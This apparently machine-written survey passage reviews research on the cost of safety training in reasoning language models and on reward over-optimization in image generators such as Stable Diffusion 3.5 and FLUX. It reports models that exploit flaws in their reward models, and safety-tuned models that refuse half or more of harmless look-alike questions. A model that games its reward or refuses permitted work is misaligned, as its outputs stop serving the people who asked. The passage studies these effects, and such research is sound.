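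Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning to teach refusal, rather than preference tuning in the strict sense. The baseline is the model just before safety training.

### A thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had built by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on examples of reasoning. They fine-tuned all of its weights with five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They did this with two kinds of data. In DirectRefusal, the model's thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before refusing.

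The table gives accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts whose answers an automatic judge rated harmful.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
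| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on bare refusals lowered the model's reasoning scores by 31 points on average, leaving them below where they were before it learned to reason. Training on refusals with reasoning lowered the scores by 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. This result contradicts SafeChain, which reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks.

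The team repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. Tuning on DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. Tuning on SafeChain lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by only 1 point, but that of the other, LIMO-32B, by 8. LIMO-32B's share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5% after SafeChain, so it's hard to call its lower score a trade-off for safety. Huang and colleagues guessed that DeepSeek's model lost so little because the SafeChain text was familiar to it, having been written by another DeepSeek model.

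### Training on unfamiliar text

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. The two papers share an author, so this isn't a fully independent replication. DirectRefusal lowered average accuracy on four tests from 57.8% to 18.5% for the smaller s1.1-7B, and from 68.4% to 47.0% for s1.1-32B. The 7B model's average also fell to 40.7% after STAR-1 and 21.1% after R1-ACT, two datasets whose examples reason about the request, so including reasoning in the refusals doesn't by itself protect the model.

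To fix this, they have the model restate each thought and refusal in its own words before training. They keep the original text wherever the model rambles or comments on the task instead of doing it. After training on the rewritten data, the small model scored 48.7%, 44.1% and 42.3% on the three datasets, with nearly the same safety scores on requests for harmful content. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also has the model generate its own safety data.

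Results on DeepSeek's models support the same conclusion. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on STAR-1 lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score by about 4 points, compared with 17 for s1.1-7B, though on a different set of tests. STAR-1's text came from DeepSeek-R1.

Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, however. Rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces its one fixed sentence of thought with reasoning that is more varied and probably longer. The runs also seem noisy, since training on 600 unrewritten examples apparently gave 16.4% accuracy in one of Xie and colleagues' experiments and 29.0% in another.

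### The cost of refusing too much

XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of them. It refused about half after training with DirectRefusal or STAR-1, and about a fifth after training with R1-ACT.

Training on just ten examples raised the model's average safety score from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Ten examples can't teach a model what is harmful, so reasoning training had probably suppressed the model's ability to refuse without erasing it. But the resulting models also refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless questions.

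Refusals may also explain some of the lost math accuracy. The tuned models' answers to math problems shared few words with the original model's. Xie and colleagues attribute this to repeated stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question".

Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data reduces over-refusal but doesn't eliminate it. In *SAVeR²*, a model wrongly refused 5% of harmless prompts before safety training and 48% afterward. When the training included the look-alike prompts, it refused 22%, but its safety score fell from 99% to 96%. A math or science benchmark would miss most of this over-refusal because few of its questions sound dangerous.

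### Safety training with little or no loss

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained on the same DirectRefusal data but used LoRA to restrict the weight changes. At rank 1, the strictest setting, the change to each weight matrix is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, training then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

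LoRA made three DeepSeek models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses on some tests and gains on others. Full fine-tuning lowered reasoning accuracy. This is probably the most informative comparison in the literature on reasoning models, because both methods trained on the same refusals. It shows that neither learning to refuse nor training on very short thoughts has to damage reasoning. Most of the damage from full fine-tuning seems to come from weight changes that weren't necessary for learning to refuse.

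Xie and colleagues also found no loss when they trained with a version of LoRA on their rewritten data. Average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. With the original data, the same method left three safety scores unchanged, so that run probably barely changed the model and isn't evidence about the tax.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA was no longer effective on ordinary chat models. Likewise, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues found that supervised safety training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score from 67.3 to 57.1 with full fine-tuning and to 51.2 with LoRA.

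Reinforcement learning may also avoid much of the loss. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Supervised fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy on AIME but lowered it on GPQA. Reinforcement learning improved safety and slightly raised accuracy on AIME 2024. This fits the idea that training on unfamiliar text causes the loss, since reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers.

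### Removing the conflicting part of each update

In February 2026, Sun and colleagues published a method that changes the direction of each training step. It works as follows:

1. Take 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. For a small batch of each kind, compute the gradient, the direction in weight space that most affects how well the model predicts those answers.
2. Turn the two gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂. These stand in for general ability.
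3. Compute the safety gradient g as usual, and subtract the part that lies along those directions: g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂.
4. Update the weights with what is left. Recompute u₁ and u₂ every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 in DPO, because the important directions shift as the weights change.

Suppose there is one ability direction, (1, 0), and the safety gradient is (1, 1.73), which has length 2 and lies 60 degrees from it. Subtracting the part of the gradient that lies along the ability direction leaves (0, 1.73). The step keeps 87% of its length and, to a first approximation, doesn't affect the protected ability. It also improves safety faster than any other direction with that property. The guarantee holds only for small steps and only for abilities that the reference examples represent.

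The researchers tested this on chat models, not reasoning models. The table shows the results of supervised safety training followed by DPO. It gives unweighted averages for their four safety tests and six general tests, and a separate score for IFEval, one of the six, which measures instruction following.

| Model and version | Safety | General ability | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 55.8 | 56.9 | 64.3 |
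| Ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| With projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 64.0 |
| Weight averaging instead | 77.6 | 54.5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 62.7 | 49.3 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 79.7 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| With projection | 80.0 | 47.9 | 57.7 |
| Weight averaging instead | 72.7 | 48.2 | 62.1 |

Projection cut the alignment tax from 5.1 points to 1.9 in Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 in Llama, with almost no change in average safety. Weight averaging preserved about as much general ability but lowered safety by 7 to 11 points.

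These averages are a better guide than the paper's headline "average gain", which rises from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen. That figure averages the percentage change on each test, so tests with very low starting scores dominate it. About 7.5 points of the 8.8-point rise come from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where projection raised the score from 0.53% to 3.03%.

It's also unclear how specific the protected directions are, because SimpleQA scores recovered just as well when the reference examples were only grade-school math problems. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in general data.

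Niu, Xiao and colleagues apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025). They record the inputs K that each layer receives on 1,000 general examples, and allow only weight changes Δ for which ΔK is close to zero, so the layer's outputs on those examples hardly change. On Llama 3 8B, grade-school math accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.4%, and the largest loss on seven general tests was 2.9 points, in chat quality. The usual KL penalty also protected general ability, but removed much of the safety improvement.

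*SAVeR²*, from November 2026, applies projection to reasoning models. It trains on safety and reasoning problems together and corrects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, so it keeps any overlap that helps both. Average scores on five general tests went from 45.9 to 47.4 in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion and from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion. The paper describes the tax as effectively eliminated, which slightly overstates the result, because the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Projection accounts for only part of the result. Without it, that model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

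### A geometric theory of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a mathematical account of why projection might work. At any layer, a language model represents its input as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction v in this space, and each capability to another. Together the capability directions span a subspace C. The tax rate is the squared length of the part of v that lies inside it:

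τ = ‖P_C v‖²,

where v has length 1 and P_C is projection onto C. With a single capability at an angle α to safety, this is cos² α. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the rate is 0.25. At 90 degrees it is zero, and the model can become safer without affecting the capability at all.

The rate is better understood as a measure of entanglement than of loss. A rate of 0.25 doesn't mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability. If training can move the representation by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). At 60 degrees, where the rate is 0.25, that is 0.87B, the same 87% as in the projection example. Because the rate is a square, it also doesn't show whether the overlap helps or hurts. It is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but moving straight toward safety raises the capability at 60 degrees and lowers it at 120.

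Young also predicts that the rate falls as models grow, though part of it remains at any size. That part comes from overlap built into the tasks, as when persuasive and manipulative writing draw on the same skills. The rest arises because a model must fit many unrelated features into limited space. If m unrelated capabilities point in random directions in a model with d dimensions, this second part is about m/d. For 40 capabilities, it would be 0.01 with 4,000 dimensions and 0.005 with 8,000.

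All of this assumes that safety and capabilities behave like linear directions. The evidence for this is fairly good for refusal. Young cites work showing that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses, and that adding directions to a model's internal state can steer its behavior. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's success with rank-1 updates is also consistent with this. The evidence is much weaker for an ability as broad as reasoning. Young also acknowledges that finer safety judgments, such as telling chemistry homework from a request to make a dangerous compound, may need more than one direction. The theory also describes only small changes to the model.

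The paper contains no experiments. Young shows that several earlier results fit the theory but doesn't count them as evidence, since many other theories would fit them too. Young's explanation for the large losses that Huang and colleagues measured, a high overlap between reasoning and safety, looks doubtful. LoRA taught the same refusals with little loss, which suggests that the overlap is small and that full fine-tuning moved the weights in unnecessary directions. To test the theory properly, Young proposes measuring the angles before training and predicting the loss on each task.

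## Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with and without a penalty for drift

The KL penalty on drift from the base model has had mixed results in language models. It didn't fully restore InstructGPT's reading scores, and in one safety experiment it protected general ability but removed much of the safety improvement. It worked better in an image generator. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the released version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from Stability AI, as their base model and trained it on three rewards, each time with and without the penalty.

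Only one of the three rewards is a model of human preference. The other two are automatic checks of ability, one for drawing the right objects and one for spelling words correctly. The experiments therefore also show whether training for an ability can make people like the pictures less.

### Making a deterministic sampler random

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a flow model. During training, developers mix a real picture x₀ with random noise n,

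x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · n,

and the network learns the velocity v = n − x₀, the direction from picture to noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves backward in small steps of size h, subtracting h · v each time.

GRPO makes the better outputs in a group more probable, which requires calculating how probable each step was. In an ordinary flow model, the current noisy picture completely determines the next one, so there is no usable probability to adjust. The starting noise is also the only source of variety, so training has little chance of producing better outputs to learn from.

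Liu and colleagues made each step random:

x_(t−h) = x_t − h · [ v + (σ² / 2t) · n̂ ] + σ√h · ε.

Here ε is fresh random noise, σ sets its strength, and n̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the noise in the current picture. Fresh noise alone would leave the final picture too noisy, so the term with n̂ removes more of the old noise to compensate. Liu and colleagues prove that the two effects balance, so with small enough steps the random sampler produces the same distribution of pictures as the original one.

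For example, if a single pixel has value 0.6 at t = 0.5, with v = 0.4, h = 0.1 and σ = 0.7, the ordinary step always gives 0.56. In the random version, n̂ is 0.8, so the step gives 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

Too little noise slowed learning because the model explored less, while far too much ruined the images and reduced the reward to zero. The team generated training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. These images had blurred details and shifted colors, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better.

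### Measuring drift with two velocity fields

Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The network determines its center, but its width is fixed. For two Gaussians of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centers divided by twice the variance. The tuned model and the base model start the step from the same noisy picture, so their centers differ only if their velocities do:

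KL = (h / 2) · ( σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ )² · ‖v − v_base‖².

The program computes the penalty by giving both models the same noisy picture, subtracting one velocity field from the other, and summing the squared differences. It then multiplies the sum by β, which was 0.04 for the two automatic checks and 0.01 for human preference.

The penalty weighs later steps more heavily. Liu and colleagues set σ = 0.7 · √(t/(1 − t)), which makes the multiplier in front of the squared difference proportional to (1 − t)/t. The penalty for the same difference in velocity is therefore 81 times as large at t = 0.1, when the picture is nearly finished, as at t = 0.9. Because layout forms before fine detail, the penalty probably protects detail more than it protects variety in layout.

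### Three rewards and their side effects

For composition, the prompts followed GenEval's templates and asked for images such as a photo of four giraffes or of a bench to the left of a bear. An object detector checked each image, and partly correct images received partial credit. For text, each prompt asked for a sign with certain words on it, and the reward fell with each character that would need correcting, so one wrong letter in an eight-letter word gave 0.875. For human preference, the reward came from PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images made from the same prompt.

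The team looked for side effects on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. DeQA rates technical quality, including blur and damaged texture, and the aesthetic score rates beauty. ImageReward and PickScore predict which images people would prefer.

| Training | Score on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
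| Composition, no penalty | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Composition, with penalty | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| Preference, no penalty | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
| Preference, with penalty | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

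Without the penalty, composition training badly damaged image quality and cut ImageReward in half. The reward in that run had nothing to do with human preference, so this kind of loss isn't limited to preference tuning. When the reward comes from a detector that counts giraffes, a smeared giraffe earns as much as a sharp one, as long as the detector picks up both. Only the penalty can then favor the sharp giraffe, because it makes the base model's probabilities count when rewards are equal.

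Narrow training can also damage another ability. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model to render text without a penalty for drift, and its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

With the penalty, composition training reached the same GenEval score as without it. Technical quality stayed almost the same, and ImageReward rose above the base model's. Only the aesthetic score fell noticeably, by 0.14.

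The penalty may have preserved more ability here than in InstructGPT because image quality matters on every prompt, whereas few chat prompts use the skills needed for a reading test. A model that stays close to the base model when drawing giraffes also keeps its ability to draw sharp pictures of other things.

### Better reliability and new ability

Training on composition also improved results on other tests. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses different objects and relationships, Stable Diffusion's score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and its score for numbers of objects rose from 0.593 to 0.675. Of the seven scores, only texture fell, from 0.734 to 0.724. In another experiment, the team trained the model on 60 kinds of object, and its GenEval score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects also improved at drawing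 five or six, from 13% to 48%.

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined how much of this ability the base model already had. They drew 32 images per prompt from the base model and from the released composition model trained with the penalty. They counted an image as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of objects, which is stricter than GenEval's usual rule.

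For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colors, training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. The base model already succeeded at least once on nearly every prompt, but it needed 4 to 10 tries to match the success rate of one image from the tuned model.

For spatial relations, by contrast, tuning raised the share of correct images from 16% to 94%, while the base model succeeded at least once in 128 tries on only 89% of the prompts. On 31 prompts where the base model had failed in all 32 tries each, the tuned model succeeded 93% of the time. When images for these prompts contained both objects, the base model arranged them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% for the tuned model. This is good evidence that training added something useful that repeated sampling couldn't easily provide.

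The same detector supplied the reward and graded the results, and its mistakes affect what the model learns. When asked for a purple bear, the base model drew a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong. The model trained with the penalty kept drawing the toy, while the one trained without it learned to draw the animal and passed every time.

But the model trained without the penalty also got noticeably worse on ten of the 553 prompts, compared with one prompt for the model trained with it. Its success rate for a white sandwich fell from 28% to 3%, whereas the penalized model's rose to 84%.

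### The variety that the quality scores missed

Liu and colleagues found that after preference training without the penalty, the images converged on one style, and different seeds (sets of starting noise) gave nearly the same picture. The scores in the table don't measure this loss of variety, because each one rates images one at a time. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty prevented it, but they support this with example pictures and no numerical measure of diversity.

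Three later papers used a vision network to estimate how different the images for one prompt were. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, and He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained it on GenEval. Zhang and Liu measured the released composition model. The papers use different scales, so their numbers are comparable only within a row.

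| Source | Reward | Base model | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Dirac Delta* | PickScore | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.401 |
| He and colleagues | GenEval | 21.8 | 15.9 | 21.7 |
| Zhang and Liu | GenEval | 0.36 | – | 0.24 |

In the PickScore experiment, the penalty preserved less than a tenth of the variety that training removed without it. This result came from a separate training run, so it doesn't directly contradict the pictures in *Flow-GRPO*, but it makes it hard to accept the general claim that the penalty prevents collapse.

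The penalty seems to have worked almost perfectly for He and colleagues, but their model might have lost more variety with further training. When they measured it, its GenEval score was only 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the model without a penalty. The released model reached 0.95 with the penalty and lost a third of its variety.

As with language models, part of the measured loss only reflects fewer wrong outputs. But Zhang and Liu found the largest drop on spatial relations, where the tuned model tended to repeat one stereotyped layout. A penalty that is weak in the early steps would allow this.

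A stronger penalty would probably keep more variety but make images match prompts and human preferences less well. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a trade-off between these goals, both for its own method and for Flow-GRPO.

### The cost in training time

Liu and colleagues found that the model trained with the penalty could reach the same reward as the one trained without it, with little damage to quality, but took longer. They argue that the penalty is therefore not equivalent to early stopping, which also limits the damage but leaves the reward lower.

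He and colleagues measured the delay in a counting experiment. They trained the model to draw one to nine objects and also tested it on ten. The table shows accuracy after 2,000 training steps.

| Version | One to nine objects | Ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28% | 1% |
| β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
| β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% |

The stronger penalty greatly slowed progress on both tasks. The weaker one slowed progress on the trained task but hardly affected the new one.

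To reduce the delay, He and colleagues penalize only about 10% of the images, those that rank much higher under the training reward than under two other reward models, because such a gap suggests the training reward is wrong. They also periodically replace the base model in the penalty with a more recent copy, and give extra credit to good images that look different from the rest of their group.

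With these changes, the model reached 0.95 on GenEval in 2,000 steps, and its diversity score rose to 24.95, above the base model's. The training directly rewarded that kind of diversity, so the increase isn't independent evidence of more useful variety. HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, is a better test. The base model scored 9.70 on it, compared with 6.73 after ordinary training without a penalty and 9.27 with the new method. The new method therefore avoided most of the loss in predicted preference.

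### Limiting each update

GRPO's other safeguard is clipping, which applies to each update separately. For each denoising step, the training program computes a ratio r, the step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. The program stops pushing r up once it exceeds a fixed upper limit for a good image, and stops pushing it down once it falls below a fixed lower limit for a bad image.

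Wang and colleagues found that this safeguard fails in flow models. If an update shifts the center of a step's Gaussian by d, and s is the standard deviation, then

log r = (d · ε)/s − ‖d‖²/(2s²).

The first term averages zero and the second is always negative, so r tends to fall below 1, and for good images it rarely reaches the upper limit. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, it never did at any denoising step. Training could therefore push without restraint toward images with high rewards, including those whose rewards were mistakenly high.

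GRPO-Guard corrects the bias in the ratio and evens out the influence of different denoising steps. Wang and colleagues tested it without a KL penalty and averaged three measures of image quality, with the base model set to 1. After text training, the average was 0.88 with ordinary clipping and 0.99 with GRPO-Guard, which thus removed nearly all the damage. The GenEval score also recovered from 0.52 to 0.65. After composition training, GRPO-Guard raised the average only from 0.84 to 0.89, removing about a third of the damage. Human judges compared 100 pairs of images for each task and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images on both.

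Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correct clipping can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. Such a flaw can also be hard to notice. After ordinary training on PickScore, the quality average rose to 1.16, but the model drew nearly identical faces from different seeds and distorted people's bodies. PickScore and the other preference models were trained on similar human judgments, so they may miss the same problems. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about their own quality scores.

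*Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that the ratio is too noisy to use as a limit. At a KL divergence of 0.5, for example, log r averages −0.5 but has a standard deviation of 1, so whether clipping occurs often depends on chance. The paper's method computes the exact divergence between the model before and after the update, using the same kind of formula as the penalty. It blocks an update only if the divergence is already above a threshold and the update would probably increase it.

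Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on GenEval2, a newer version of the composition test, and its images for other prompts were rated with PickScore. Drift is the KL divergence from the base model, multiplied by 1,000.

| Version | GenEval2 | PickScore, other prompts | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 2.34 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 2.05 |
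| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 1.16 |

Flow-DPPO drifted half as far as Flow-GRPO and did better on both tests. Its predicted preference score rose above the base model's. Ping and colleagues describe their methods as the best in this setting, but GRPO-Guard scored higher on the training task. GRPO-Guard also drifted almost as far as Flow-GRPO without the same loss on other prompts, so the direction of the drift seems to matter as well as its size.

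A KL penalty can still help when each update is limited. Ping and colleagues tried three penalty strengths on another image model, FLUX.2 klein, which they trained on GenEval2 and several preference scores together. A moderate penalty (β = 0.001) reduced early exploitation of the preference scores and gave a higher final GenEval2 score than no penalty, without lowering any of the other final rewards.

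## FLUX trained on a model of human taste in images

Two of the three rewards in the Stable Diffusion experiments checked for objects or spelling. HPS-v2.1 is a reward model trained on people's choices between images, so training on it is closer to what people usually mean by preference tuning. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it to train FLUX.1-dev, an open image model with 12 billion parameters. The tuned models scored higher on HPS-v2.1, but they followed the prompt less often and their images became more alike.

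### Which scores rose and which fell

CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions. Its score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and a text. HPS-v2.1 has the same design, but its developers trained CLIP further on human comparisons of images, so its score also reflects how much people like the look of a picture.

The team trained FLUX for 300 steps with Flow-GRPO and, separately, with DanceGRPO, another version of GRPO for image generators.

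| Version | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.315 | 0.240 | 1.670 | 6.42 |
| After DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.293 | 0.241 | 1.664 | 6.07 |
| After Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.283 | 0.239 | 1.703 | 5.89 |

FLUX's score on GenEval, the composition test, fell from about two-thirds to about half. Its scores on PickScore and ImageReward, which were also trained on human choices, changed little, and its aesthetic score fell. Those scores should have risen too if people generally liked the new pictures better, so most of the gain looks like over-optimization of one reward model.

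The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. In *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025), DanceGRPO raised FLUX's HPS score from 0.305 to 0.353, about as much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but lowered CLIP similarity by only 3%, compared with their 7%. Both papers test DanceGRPO as a competitor to their own method. Chen and colleagues also ran Flow-GRPO with settings that had worked for a different reward, PickScore, and better settings might have reduced the loss.

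Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar trade-off in a much smaller model, Janus-Pro-1B. Training on HPS raised the model's HPS and aesthetic scores, but composition got worse and the pictures became unrealistically colorful. On WISE, a test whose prompts require some knowledge of the world, the model's consistency with the prompt still rose from 0.24 to 0.30. A weak base model can apparently improve at one kind of prompt-following while getting worse at another.

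### Variety across 3,200 prompts

Chen and colleagues built a test called DivGenBench to measure the loss of variety. It has 800 prompts for each of four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the prompts specify | What the score measures | FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | age, ethnicity, gender and features | average similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
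| Style | one of 27 art styles | coverage of real paintings | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Layout | two to five objects of one kind | how differently images of one prompt place the objects | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Tone | brightness, contrast or saturation | spread of these three properties across images | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

To measure style coverage, a program matches each generated picture to the most similar painting in a large collection and counts how many different paintings are matched. From that count, it estimates the share of the collection that an unlimited supply of generated pictures would match. It then divides that share by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 would mean that the generated pictures were as varied in style as real art. FLUX scored 0.179 before training with Flow-GRPO, which cut the score by three-quarters.

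Most measures of variety compare several images made from the same prompt, but here only the layout score does. The other three compare images whose prompts ask for different things. A model that draws nearly the same face for an elderly South Asian woman and a young white man has lost variety, but it is also failing to follow its prompts. The layout score is flawed too, because it treats two images with different numbers of objects as more varied even when one of the numbers is wrong.

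Twenty human evaluators also saw the difference when they looked at 80 sets of images and chose which of five models best showed the variety described in the prompts. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time, the model tuned with DanceGRPO 10.3% and the one tuned with Flow-GRPO 7.7%. The supplement to *Taming Preference Mode Collapse* includes a prompt for a very dark picture of a room with a shelf. Neither tuned model made the room dark, though the base model left out the shelf.

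### Glossy pictures score well whatever the prompt

Chen and colleagues trace the collapse to a bias in the reward model, HPS-v2.1. For a prompt asking for a minimalist picture, it gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered image that a person would mark down. It scored such glossy images lower when the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt. As with language models, training turns a small, consistent difference in reward into a large difference in probability, so a model trained for long enough on a reward that slightly favors gloss will make every image glossy.

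Other teams have seen the same effect. He et al. found that Flow-GRPO added unwanted detail when they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that DanceGRPO with HPSv2 tends to add meaningless accessories, unrequested objects and spots of light. The harm depends on the starting model, however. According to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with bright light, rich detail and vivid color, but training on it improved a version of FLUX that fills in missing parts of pictures, because that model's images were plain before training.

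The best test of the bias uses prompts for pictures most people wouldn't like. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request effects such as bad lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. Image generators produced one picture from each original caption and another from its rewrite. A judge model, which agreed closely with human raters, then picked the picture that better fit the rewritten prompt.

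The researchers then checked which picture each reward model scored higher for the rewritten prompt. Plain CLIP's choice matched the judge's 91.3% of the time, PickScore's 85.1%, HPS-v2.1's 56.5% and the newer HPSv3's 38.1%. HPS-v2.1 began as CLIP, so hard-to-interpret prompts alone can't explain its lower match rate. Training on human preferences seems to have made conventional beauty affect the scores more than the prompt does.

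HPSv3 is therefore a doubtful replacement, even though the paper *HPSv3* reports that the model causes fewer stray accessories and light effects. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example of HPSv3 scoring a color picture higher when the prompt was for a black-and-white one. One reason may be how its developers chose their data. Guo and colleagues point out that the developers required annotators to agree with professional artists 80% of the time and kept only image pairs with more than 95% agreement. This filtering removes careless judgments, but also most evidence that tastes differ.

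### What tuned models do with unattractive requests

Guo and colleagues also tested a version of FLUX that DanceGRPO's developers had tuned on both HPS-v2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its picture fit the request no better than its picture for the ordinary caption did, a significantly worse result than the base model's. The researchers also asked for faces with particular emotions and used a separate network to rate how well the faces matched. The rating fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for anger, from 0.50 to 0.33 for fear and from 0.48 to 0.36 for sadness, but rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for happiness.

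The comparison may understate the total effect of aesthetic tuning, because Guo and colleagues suspect that FLUX.1-dev had already received some before its release. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore succeeded about as often as its base model, which makes sense given how much better PickScore judged the rewritten prompts.

A company could reasonably make attractive pictures the default, since most customers probably want them, but these prompts explicitly asked for something else. Guo and colleagues also found that Google's Nano Banana handled both kinds of request well, so a model doesn't have to give up one to be good at the other.

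Some of the bias comes from the people who compare images. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Between two real faces, participants tended to give the higher rank to the one they found more attractive, even when the instructions mentioned only image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

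The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the HPS-v2.1 score, at 0.68. For plain CLIP, it wasn't among the five strongest correlations.

In another experiment, they kept the weights fixed and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the HPS-v2.1 score of images generated from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". After 20 adjustments, the predicted attractiveness of faces from PixArt-α, another image model, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimizing for the reward was enough to override the prompt, and forgetting can't explain this because the weights didn't change.

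### Adding CLIP to the reward

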